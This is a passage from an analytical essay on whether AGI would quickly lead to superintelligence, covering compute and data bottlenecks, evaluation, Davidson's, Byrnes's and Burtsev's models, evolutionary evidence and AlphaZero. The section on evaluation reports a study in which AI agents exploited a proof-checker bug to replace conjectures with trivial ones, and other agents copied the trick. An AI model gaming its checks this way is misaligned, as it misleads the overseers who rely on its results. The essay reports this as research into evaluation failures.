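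The first estimate has a different weakness. Taking the size of the leading models into account changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if computing power and labour were all that mattered.

Researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments by testing an idea on a small model and extrapolating. If a test at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this benefit but assume that it stays fixed. If artificial researchers became steadily better than people at extrapolating, the need for large experiments would limit progress less and less. However, small tests are least reliable for ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with model size, so a laboratory that relied on small tests might reject some of its best ideas.

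Davidson and Houlden give two reasons to doubt that there would be a severe bottleneck. First, leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more full-size experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. Second, they think methods applied after the main training depend less on large experiments. They therefore lower r only from 4 to 3 when computing power stops growing.

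Second, they cite interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by about 40%. In the formula above, the same cut would slow research by 68% at ρ = 0 and by 82% at ρ = −1. If the researchers were right, computing power matters less than the formula's equal weights suggest. But the researchers were guessing about a tenfold shortage, and artificial researchers with 900 times the labour and no more chips would face a much greater one.

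Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that σ is exactly 1, which rules out a cap. They call this assumption important, but their results can't be used as evidence for it. The newer model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only whether AI can replace human thinking and leaves the effect of limited experiments to future research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

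### Skills that need new data

A shortage of training data could slow improvement even in a laboratory with excellent algorithms. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of text needed for training is growing faster than people produce useful new text. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. A better approach is to have a model work longer on a problem and then train its successor on the best answers. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can identify many of those answers.

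*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, describes a dispute over whether a lack of data could slow AI progress. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research itself takes many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments to run, coordinating dozens of projects and operating enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so even a system that learned more from each example would have too few examples to learn from.

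Reed uses the chip manufacturer TSMC to show why collecting training data would take time. He expects that even if every employee wore a camera and explained what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, reports a shortage of experts. One of his projects needs specialists who can trick AI models into following hostile instructions, and the number of top specialists available to hire is limited.

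The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a model to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field and skill. If he is right, mastering AI research would give a system little of what it needs for law, medicine or manufacturing, and each field would require its own slow and expensive data collection.

Davidson replies that an AI's skills don't have to transfer to new fields if its ability to learn does. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. He expects automated researchers to find a learning algorithm this efficient. They could develop it mostly in digital environments and use a small amount of human data to check that it worked in new fields. He also expects companies to buy or produce whatever data they need, since they already spend billions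 of dollars a year on data.

A teenager learning to drive is good evidence that efficient learning is possible, but not that an automated laboratory would work out how to achieve it within months. The example also leaves out the teenager's years of seeing, moving and dealing with people before the first driving lesson. Digital environments can't easily provide equivalent experience. To build a realistic simulation of a hospital, for example, its makers must already know a lot about how hospitals work.

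The meaning of r also depends on how much data people still have to supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers may be able to benefit from cleaning up existing text only once. Training environments are easier to add, and AI may eventually build them without much help. But if past gains came partly from data that human experts produced, adding artificial researchers wouldn't reproduce those gains unless these researchers could replace the experts too.

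New concepts may be harder to get than new examples. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, gravity and electromagnetism. People developed those concepts slowly, by observing the world and testing their ideas against it.

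### Who can judge superhuman work?

An automated laboratory needs a way to measure whether each new system is better than the last. Human experts can compare answers as long as they understand them, and they can write tests with known solutions, but neither method works well once the systems surpass the experts. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and warn that without fast, reliable feedback at superhuman levels, self-improvement could stall or even make systems worse.

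A system may learn to get high scores without getting better at the task. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it to "solve" more problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

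Even in mathematics, where checking is unusually easy, strong optimisation can exploit a faulty test. The agents' objections suggest that AI could help catch such failures. Genewein and colleagues think stronger institutions among the agents could have contained the cheating, although the agents acting as referees would have to resist persuasion and collusion.

They also consider tests that could keep getting harder without human help. Systems could compete against each other, or one could set problems for another to solve. Laboratories could also judge systems by their contributions to science, which would be difficult to fake for long. But scientific results arrive slowly and irregularly, so a laboratory might wait months to learn which of two designs was better.

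The evaluation problem is less serious for algorithmic efficiency, because a program can measure efficiency just as reliably when the researcher is superhuman. Efficiency could therefore keep rising after progress in broader abilities has stopped or become hard to measure.

### Factories, money and training runs

More chips would relieve many of these shortages, but they take time to make. Genewein and colleagues point out that artificial researchers can't speed up physical manufacturing as much as they can speed up thinking. New materials and machines need physical tests, and thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster.

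At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI chips would rise by only about a third in three months. An intelligence explosion that lasted a few months would therefore have to run mostly on the chips that existed when it began, while one that lasted several years could use many more.

Hardware can't keep growing at its present rate indefinitely either. If spending on it kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 10,000 times higher after ten years. Cunningham and colleagues note that economic growth may be too slow to support this investment. They also report local opposition in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even with enough money and permits, large models would still face limits, because chips can spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips.

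Training time limits the pace of improvement even when no new hardware is needed. Suppose a training run takes three months, and researchers then make training eight times as efficient. On the same chips, the laboratory could spend another three months training a model with eight times the effective compute. It could instead double the effective compute in about 23 days, or match the old model in about 11 days. A shorter run means giving up some of the possible gain in capability.

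An accelerating laboratory would have to keep choosing how much of its progress to put into shortening training runs, because three-month runs would soon delay the rest of its work. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the progress goes into shorter runs, and their main conclusions stayed the same. A laboratory can also avoid some of the waiting by training a finished model further or improving the software around it, as long as those gains last.

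### Which step does each obstacle affect?

Ideas already get harder to find on the way to AGI, and human researchers need chips, money and data. These obstacles could delay AGI by years. Reed's argument applies at this stage too, because full automation of AI research will come later if AI can't master that research without data that take years to collect. Once a system has mastered it, any remaining shortage of human data would mainly affect other fields.

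The shortage of computing power for experiments would change most between the two steps. Until now, companies have added researchers and chips at roughly similar rates, but full automation could multiply research labour by hundreds while the number of chips hardly changed. Methods that need larger models would also slow progress in a rapid second step, because there would be no time to build the larger computers that researchers can wait for on the way to AGI.

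Evaluation above human level is almost entirely a problem for the second step, from AGI to superintelligence. People can't yet judge every answer from today's systems, but while the goal is AGI, they can compare a system with human experts. Beyond AGI, that comparison shows only that the system has passed the experts.

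## If AGI is hard to build, will superintelligence be hard to reach from it?

If AGI arrives decades later than AI companies hope, it could be because good ideas in AI are scarce, or only because researchers lacked one idea or enough chips. Whether the delay is evidence that superintelligence will also be hard to reach therefore depends on how people finally reached AGI.

### Scaling until the chips run out

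A laboratory might reach AGI by training a model on nearly all the computing power it can get. To train a much larger one, it would have to wait for new chips or find better algorithms.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a simple model to show how limited computing power could delay superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows continuously at 25% a year. In one of his scenarios, better software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If AGI arrives when there is eight times as much computing power as it needs, the supply reaches the required level in about 10 years, before the software is ready, so hardware causes no delay. Reaching that level takes almost 16 years if there is only twice as much computing power as AGI needs, and more than 18 if AGI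 needs all of it.

Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration, and the supply may grow much faster. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take less than four years. But at any growth rate, an AGI that uses up the available hardware leaves little for the next jump.

### A model built on effective compute

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) works out in detail how the difficulty of building AGI affects the speed of the transition to it. By "AGI" he means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His model assumes that current methods would produce AGI with enough effective compute, and that better algorithms only reduce the physical computation required.

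The transition begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and take less than a year to put in place. The transition is therefore the last part of the first step. Its length depends on how much more effective compute is needed to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute grows.

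Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. He guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about 90,000-fold in total, might be enough. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 100-fold. The table shows how his estimate of the transition changes as he adds detail.

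| Version of the estimate | Length of the transition |
|---|---|
| 10,000-fold growth at about 3-fold a year, from human investment alone | 8 years |
| Human investment alone, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also does some of the research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 years |

In the model, the transition is shorter if AGI is easier to build, for two reasons. If AGI is only slightly beyond today's systems, the distance between partial and full automation can't be very large. The biggest training run would also use only a small share of the world's chips at that point, so a company could get through the transition quickly by using more of them.

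The difficulty of building AGI is fairly weakly linked to the difficulty of reaching superintelligence from it. In Davidson's simulations, making AGI about 100,000 times easier to train made its median arrival date almost ten years earlier but shortened the median transition only from 2.9 years to 1.7. Part of that reduction comes from his assumptions, because the simulations tend to pair a difficult AGI with a large gap between partial and full automation.

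If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a longer transition makes AGI arrive sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has more time to help with the remaining research. Davidson reports in a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that shortening the transition by two years delays AGI by about three. If AGI arrives late, it could therefore follow an unusually rapid transition.

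Davidson guesses that the second step, from AGI to superintelligence, would take less than a year. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year when he wrote, and he expects AGI to increase the labour available for improving them more than tenfold. The first doubling after AGI might then take a month or less. He counts AI as superintelligent if it very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is easier to meet than the DeepMind standard of outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

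If training an AGI takes a lot of computation, that could even help with the step to superintelligence, because the chips that trained the AGI can then run copies of it. Davidson's best guess is that training an AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁶ operations a second. The hardware needed to finish that training in 100 days could run more than 10 trillion copies. If training took only 10²⁸ operations and each copy needed the same computation to run, the hardware could run only about 100,000. Davidson warns that fewer copies than that might not speed up research much.

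These results apply only if more effective compute is enough. The model leaves out training data and the discovery of entirely new methods. If AGI depends on such a discovery, it doesn't matter how much compute current methods would need.

### When one idea is missing

While researchers look for a missing idea, companies keep building data centres for the AI they already have. Once someone finds the idea, companies can use it in those data centres immediately. This is a compute overhang, and it grows as long as the search continues. If the new method needs only a ten-thousandth of a company's chips to train one AGI, the company could run 10,000 different experiments at the same time, or try a far larger version straight away.

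In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that when AGI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs at human speed. A commenter on his essay estimates that a training run using 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 five years later. The budget for one such run in 2025 would then pay for almost seven.

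The overhang is large only if the new method needs little compute. If its first working version needs every available chip, its developers face the same shortage as a lab that reached AGI by scaling.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away and that language models will never reach it. By his standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He argues in this essay that a much better kind of AI is possible, but he doesn't argue for his claim about language models.

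Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with similar structures, and he sees it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into the genome, and people with the same basic brain design later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. It could be simple and still take a long time to find, as some elegant mathematical proofs do.

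Byrnes expects most of the work to come before anyone notices the new method. Language models gained impressive abilities early by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to develop its understanding from scratch, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from doing useful intellectual work that language models can't do. So by the time it looked impressive, its developers would have solved nearly every problem.

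He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads the scenario *AI 2027* as requiring millions. The developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious, or let copies combine what they learn.

Byrnes also expects training a human-level AGI to take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He thinks a single gaming chip might be enough, although researchers would probably use at least ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. The system could therefore go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and might even do so in a single training run.

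Byrnes thinks the jump from AGI to superintelligence wouldn't need recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's formula, improvement speeds up when more effort goes into it (optimisation power) or when the system becomes easier to improve (lower recalcitrance). People who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion usually think improvements will get harder to find, but AI will add research labour fast enough to more than compensate. Byrnes instead expects improvements to become easy once people have the right method, so a small human team could make them. Self-improving AI would only shorten an already short transition.

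Byrnes also considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. The objection is that speed, size and copying could make up for a system's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so developers would use them early and have fewer easy gains left for later. Byrnes replies that some other obstacle would then have to keep the system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research while still letting it do impressive work, and he can't think of one.

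### Would weaker versions come first?

A commenter on the essay suggests that efficiency could be the obstacle. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain, so developers would run it in a large data centre. There it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The same commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level.

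Another objection is that evolution keeps small changes that are useful in themselves, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many of them. If there were 20, for example, researchers might build an early AGI with only a few and then spend years finding the rest. Byrnes answers that a system with important parts missing wouldn't yet impress anyone.

A third commenter defends him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The example supports the prediction of a sudden jump if researchers copy the brain, but supports it much less if they invent their own design and test it as they go.

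There may also be no large missing idea. One commenter cites Beren Millidge, who attributes most algorithmic progress to data, as believing that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter adds that several other kinds of neural network perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, a sudden discovery of the kind Byrnes expects is unlikely.

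The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also depends on when the counting starts. Byrnes starts counting when the new system can do impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, the new system must be more capable to reach that point, so more of the work falls before the count begins. The estimate could therefore shrink even if the total effort needed to reach superintelligence stayed the same.

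His claim that a quick second step could follow a long search is better supported than his number. The objections are mainly reasons to think that several ideas are missing, or that the idea would at first work only at great expense.

### Copying people

An AGI that copies people might be relatively easy to build but hard to improve. It could be made by training on human text or by emulating brains. Chalmers doubted that emulation was "extendible", or easy for people to improve. Byrnes similarly argues that imitation quickly gives language models powerful abilities, but that existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling.

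If AGI is built by imitating human thought, it could arrive early because evolution and human culture have already developed much of what it needs to learn. Its early arrival wouldn't show that superintelligence was close, since nobody has produced examples of superhuman thought to imitate.

The ceiling may not be unique to imitation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that people also learn much of what they know from others. A brain-like AI that learned this way could also slow down near human level once it had absorbed what people had to teach.

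Developers can already train language models on problems with answers that a program can check, so the models don't have to rely only on human examples. A brain emulation could run faster than a biological brain, and many copies could run at once. Either kind of AGI could therefore do a lot of research, even if the method used to build it couldn't take it any further. The step to superintelligence would then begin with a search for a better method, perhaps the same one that people hadn't needed to build AGI. How long the search took would depend on how good the copies were at finding new ideas.

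### Research that speeds up before AGI

Christiano doubts there will be a sharp boundary between the two steps. In a passage that AI researcher Sammy Martin quotes on the forum LessWrong, Christiano predicts that "merely very powerful" AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI. The first might make the world economy grow by 50% a year, and the second by 100%. He expects the gap between them to last years rather than months or decades.

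*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's more precise prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so the world would already be changing rapidly before the most extreme growth began. Christiano still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

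He reasons that when people try hard to improve a technology, progress usually comes from many small changes. Developers will use AI for research as soon as it helps, even if an AGI would do the work better. Suppose the best AI just before AGI makes research five times as fast, and AGI makes it eight times as fast. AGI then speeds up research by only 60%. If earlier AI had not helped, the same AGI would have made research eight times as fast in one step.

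If Christiano is right, machines will do part of the work of building AGI, so the number of years it takes will understate how hard it would have been for people alone. But researchers could also observe how much automated research achieves before AGI arrives. This would be better evidence about how hard it is to get from AGI to superintelligence than the total time spent reaching AGI.

The opposing view is that general intelligence needs a particular combination of abilities, which Christiano calls the "secret sauce". Martin illustrates the disagreement with a list from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: understanding language, building on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. Suppose an AI is good at the first three but bad at the fourth. As Martin understands the debate, Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable, while researchers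 at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would expect it to be much less capable than a system with all four. If the MIRI researchers are right, AI research could speed up suddenly when AI gained the fourth ability.

Even continuous progress can be fast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates about a 15% chance of going from 20% automation to full automation in under a year, even without sudden jumps in ability.

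Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new method, but only as tools, much as existing software libraries do. Even if the models found it by themselves, he doubts this would matter much, because the dangerous jump would still come after the discovery. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if the systems that speed up research before AGI use the same basic method as AGI.

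### How feedback changes each interval

Burtsev's main model shows how the same feedback from AI to research could affect the two steps very differently. It measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress gets harder closer to the limit, so without feedback it is a quarter as fast at AGI as today, and a twenty-fifth as fast at superintelligence.

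Burtsev's baseline has no feedback from AI improvements to later research. He sets its speed so that AGI takes 24 years, which roughly matches expert surveys. Superintelligence then takes another 72 years. He adds feedback by varying the recursive gain, which measures how strongly an improvement in AI could speed up later research.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
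|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by 19.5 years, making the wait for it about five times shorter. It also cuts the interval between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than half a year, a factor of 160. The interval shrinks much more because the gains build on each other and have already accumulated by the time AGI arrives.

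These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev says that no direct measurements exist for the recursive gain in his model or for how quickly research gets harder. He also chose where to place AGI and superintelligence. Moving superintelligence from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen the interval from AGI to superintelligence without feedback from 72 years to 192.

The model is more useful for comparing different reasons why AGI might come early. If there is no feedback but people double their research effort from the start, everything happens twice as fast, so AGI takes 12 years and superintelligence another 36. With a recursive gain of 3 and no extra effort, AGI takes about as long, 12.9 years, but superintelligence follows only 11.8 years later. People would therefore have about three times as long after AGI to prepare for superintelligence in the first case.

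Feedback can also weaken before the second step is complete. Burtsev calculates when improvements in AI stop outweighing the growing difficulty of research. With a recursive gain of 3, this happens by the time AGI arrives; with a gain of 6, it happens between AGI and superintelligence; and with a gain of 15, it happens only after superintelligence. A new research paradigm could raise the limit and strengthen the feedback again.

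### What a late AGI would imply

The difficulty of building AGI is good evidence about the difficulty of getting from AGI to superintelligence only when both steps face the same obstacle. The table lists the main reasons AGI might be late and what each would imply about the second step.

| Why AGI was late | What to expect from the second step |
|---|---|
| Good ideas in AI are generally scarce | Slow progress, unless artificial researchers multiply faster than the ideas get harder to find |
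| AI gave little help with research | Slow progress, unless AGI is suddenly much more helpful |
| Training needed almost all the available chips | A wait for larger training runs, but plenty of hardware to run copies |
| Researchers lacked one idea, and the new method is cheap | Possibly very fast progress, because a large compute overhang has built up |

An early AGI isn't reliable evidence of how hard superintelligence will be to reach, either. If AGI came early because AI was already speeding up research, superintelligence could follow very soon, but if it came early by imitating people, progress might stall until someone found another method.

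So the number of years it takes to reach AGI is weak evidence about how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. The share of the world's chips that the first AGI needs, and how much AI is already speeding up research by then, would be more informative.

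## What do evolution and game-playing programs show about the distance above human level?

Nobody has built a system that surpasses people at everything, so the evidence about what lies above human level is indirect. Evolution turned something like a chimpanzee's mind into a human one, and the time it took may indicate how hard further gains would be. Game-playing programs have gone from beginner level to far beyond any person, but only in narrow fields. There are also some theoretical limits that no intelligence could exceed.

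### From apes to people

Yudkowsky argues from the fossil record that intelligence did not get sharply harder to improve as it approached human level. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that growth took roughly five million years. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

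Evolution worked the same way throughout, with mutations appearing at random and useful ones spreading. Yudkowsky reasons that if this steady pressure produced steady gains, a mind that used each gain to make the next improvement would improve at an increasing rate.

Human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains. At tenfold growth a year, AI's effective compute quadruples in about seven months. But Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and people lies in how the brain works, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when size alone helps. He takes the fourfold figure mainly as evidence against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

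He finds another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking has little value, evolution should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for the rest of the body. Instead, brains grew as they became better designed, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used.

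Human brain size seems to have stopped increasing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains very recently. Difficult births may be part of the reason, but the returns to a bigger brain may also have fallen.

The dates also have a weakness, because selection may have favored intelligence much more strongly as our ancestors came to depend on it. If so, 1.8 million years could include more selection for intelligence than the 3.2 million before them. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance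 of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. A mutation with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, or about 1.75 million years at 20 years each. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but if their benefits had become that small, few would have spread at all.

This puts a lower limit on how much each mutation helped reproduction, not on how much it raised intelligence. Yudkowsky allows one exception: if everyone wants the cleverest mate, a slight mental advantage can bring many more children. Rivalry over food or status could have the same effect. The fossil record is therefore decent evidence against a steep rise in difficulty just below human level, but it can't show that each gain in intelligence was as large as the last.

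### Culture and the target of selection

Hanson attributes much of human success to accumulated culture. People can build on the work of millions of others, while chimpanzees can pass on very little of what they learn. If he is right, comparing a chimpanzee with a civilisation that has reached the Moon greatly exaggerates the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. Language may also have been a one-time gain, with nothing comparable left for AI to discover.

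Yudkowsky replies that people may be only slightly past this threshold, because they can describe a skill but can't transfer it directly the way copies of a program can. He considers the objection that going from no sharing to 1% might be worth more than going from 1% to 99%. He answers that printing seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, even though it only improved on sharing that already existed.

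A similar argument is that humans have crossed the last threshold in thinking itself, because we can understand anything that anyone could understand. Yudkowsky finds this argument weaker because many people never grasp linear algebra. They could simulate a mathematician by following instructions on an endless paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand the algebra.

The cultural explanation makes the gap between chimpanzees and people poor evidence of what a better individual mind could do. Like Chollet's argument about civilisation, this objection is weaker when applied to a large population of AI copies.

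In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano objects that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately look for useful abilities, so they should find such changes earlier and make smoother progress.

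He accepts that large gains may have been easy to get, and mainly disputes that they would come as a surprise. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* agrees that simple changes probably existed and asks whether human engineers would miss similar ones in AI. They might, if an important change brought no visible benefit until several others were in place. Yudkowsky has also replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can bring ability in many fields at once. Byrnes's guess that the cortex runs one simple learning algorithm would help explain why.

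In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope challenges a related argument, that AI training will produce something that outpaces the training itself, just as evolution slowly built human minds that then improved their abilities far faster than evolution could. One reason to doubt this is that AI training has no equally large loss of learning left to prevent. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and human progress looked sudden on an evolutionary scale because language ended much of that loss. AI training already stores what a model learns in parameters that developers can copy.

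### Would the same stretch be easy for engineers?

Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach modern humans, even though something that was easy for evolution could still be hard for people. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get to *Homo erectus* and less than two million to get from there to modern humans. He reasons that most of the brain's structure was already there, so engineers who had managed that part should not find the small remainder harder.

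Engineers can also plan. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate stages have to be useful, while a person can picture the finished wheel and build towards it. The difficulty of evolving an ability is therefore a rough upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it, but the limit is weak for an AI whose design has little in common with a brain. Some human abilities may be easy to build into such an AI and others very hard, whatever order they evolved in.

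Luck could also distort the evolutionary evidence. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any observers will live on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar lengths of time on each lock, even if one usually takes ten hours and another a hundred. Similarly, the very unlikely steps in the history of life should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short to plausibly be one of those steps. Complex cells and multicellular life, which took about a billion years each, are better candidates.

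So the last stretch before human level probably was as easy for evolution as it looks. To conclude anything about the next stretch, we have to assume that the trend continues past human level, where the evolutionary record ends. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers some support for this assumption. Humans built a technological civilisation soon after evolving the ability, which suggests that we have close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one. It would be a coincidence if that were also the highest level possible.

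### Decades for chess, three years for images

Programs have passed the human level in games, so no such assumption is necessary there. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, has collected cases in which programs crossed the whole range of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all. They then took about 49 years to become superhuman, and another 11 to reach the best level at the time of writing. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, which they reached in 2017, and 3 more years to reach the best level of 2020. In recognizing ImageNet images, programs took only about 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained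 one.

Chess and Go programs both went past human level, including programs that ran on ordinary personal computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with the best program of 1984, which was rated 1631, the strength of a decent club player. By 2005, the leading program had passed the best humans.

These cases also show that the range of human ability can be wide. Yudkowsky argues that people exaggerate the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, because the two are close together on a scale that starts with bacteria. Yet chess programs took half a century to cross a comparable gap in skill. If AGI means a system at the level of the median person, human researchers alone might need many years to turn it into one that matches the best experts in every field.

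How long game-playing programs take to pass human level depends heavily on how much effort and hardware people supply. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an informal experiment, attributes 30–50% of the improvement in chess ratings to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Today's AI companies have far more money and chips than chess programmers ever did. The games are therefore strong evidence that human level need not be a barrier, but they tell us little about how many years AI will take to pass it.

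### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, went from below human level to above it in hours. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and no human games to learn from. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

It learned by playing against itself:

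1. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win.
2. A search used those estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess.
3. After each game, the program trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the final result.
4. The improved network guided the next search, which then found better moves still.

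Unlike a recursively self-improving system, AlphaZero improved its play but never its design, because people had fixed the network's structure, the search and the training method in advance. The four hours leave out the decades of research that led to that design. AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply and then flattened out. A system can therefore go well beyond its makers without redesigning itself, but its improvement eventually levels off if its design stays fixed.

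AlphaZero is also evidence against a ceiling at the level of human examples, since it trained without any. It learned from a clear winning condition instead. The rules allowed it to simulate games perfectly and determine each result with certainty, and self-play gave it an opponent of the right strength. In chess, nine hours of training produced about 44 million games.

Some AI research comes close to these conditions. Karpathy's AutoResearch, for example, tested each change in five minutes. At that rate, 44 million experiments would take 418 years on one chip, but only about two weeks on 10,000 chips. If each experiment needed a whole cluster for a month, one cluster would take more than three million years to run them all. Chess has a fixed goal, but research also includes choosing which question to study. A laboratory also needs some way to judge answers that its own experts can't judge.

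Mathematics falls between chess and open-ended research in how much of the work a machine can score. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a program can check. The program can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. AlphaZero's success is therefore evidence for rapid superhuman progress wherever a machine can generate and score its own practice. It is much weaker evidence about fields where people still have to decide what counts as better.

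### How far above is far?

The size of a lead over humans depends on how we measure it. Elo chess ratings are the logarithm of what Ord calls a more fundamental measure of strength. On that measure, a player with a 400-point Elo lead is ten times as strong and has ten-to-one odds of winning.

Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, a difference of 2,082 points. If programs crossed this range at an even pace in 49 years, they gained about 42 points a year. Their progress would have been linear in rating points but exponential in strength, which would have grown about 28% a year and about 160,000-fold over the whole period.

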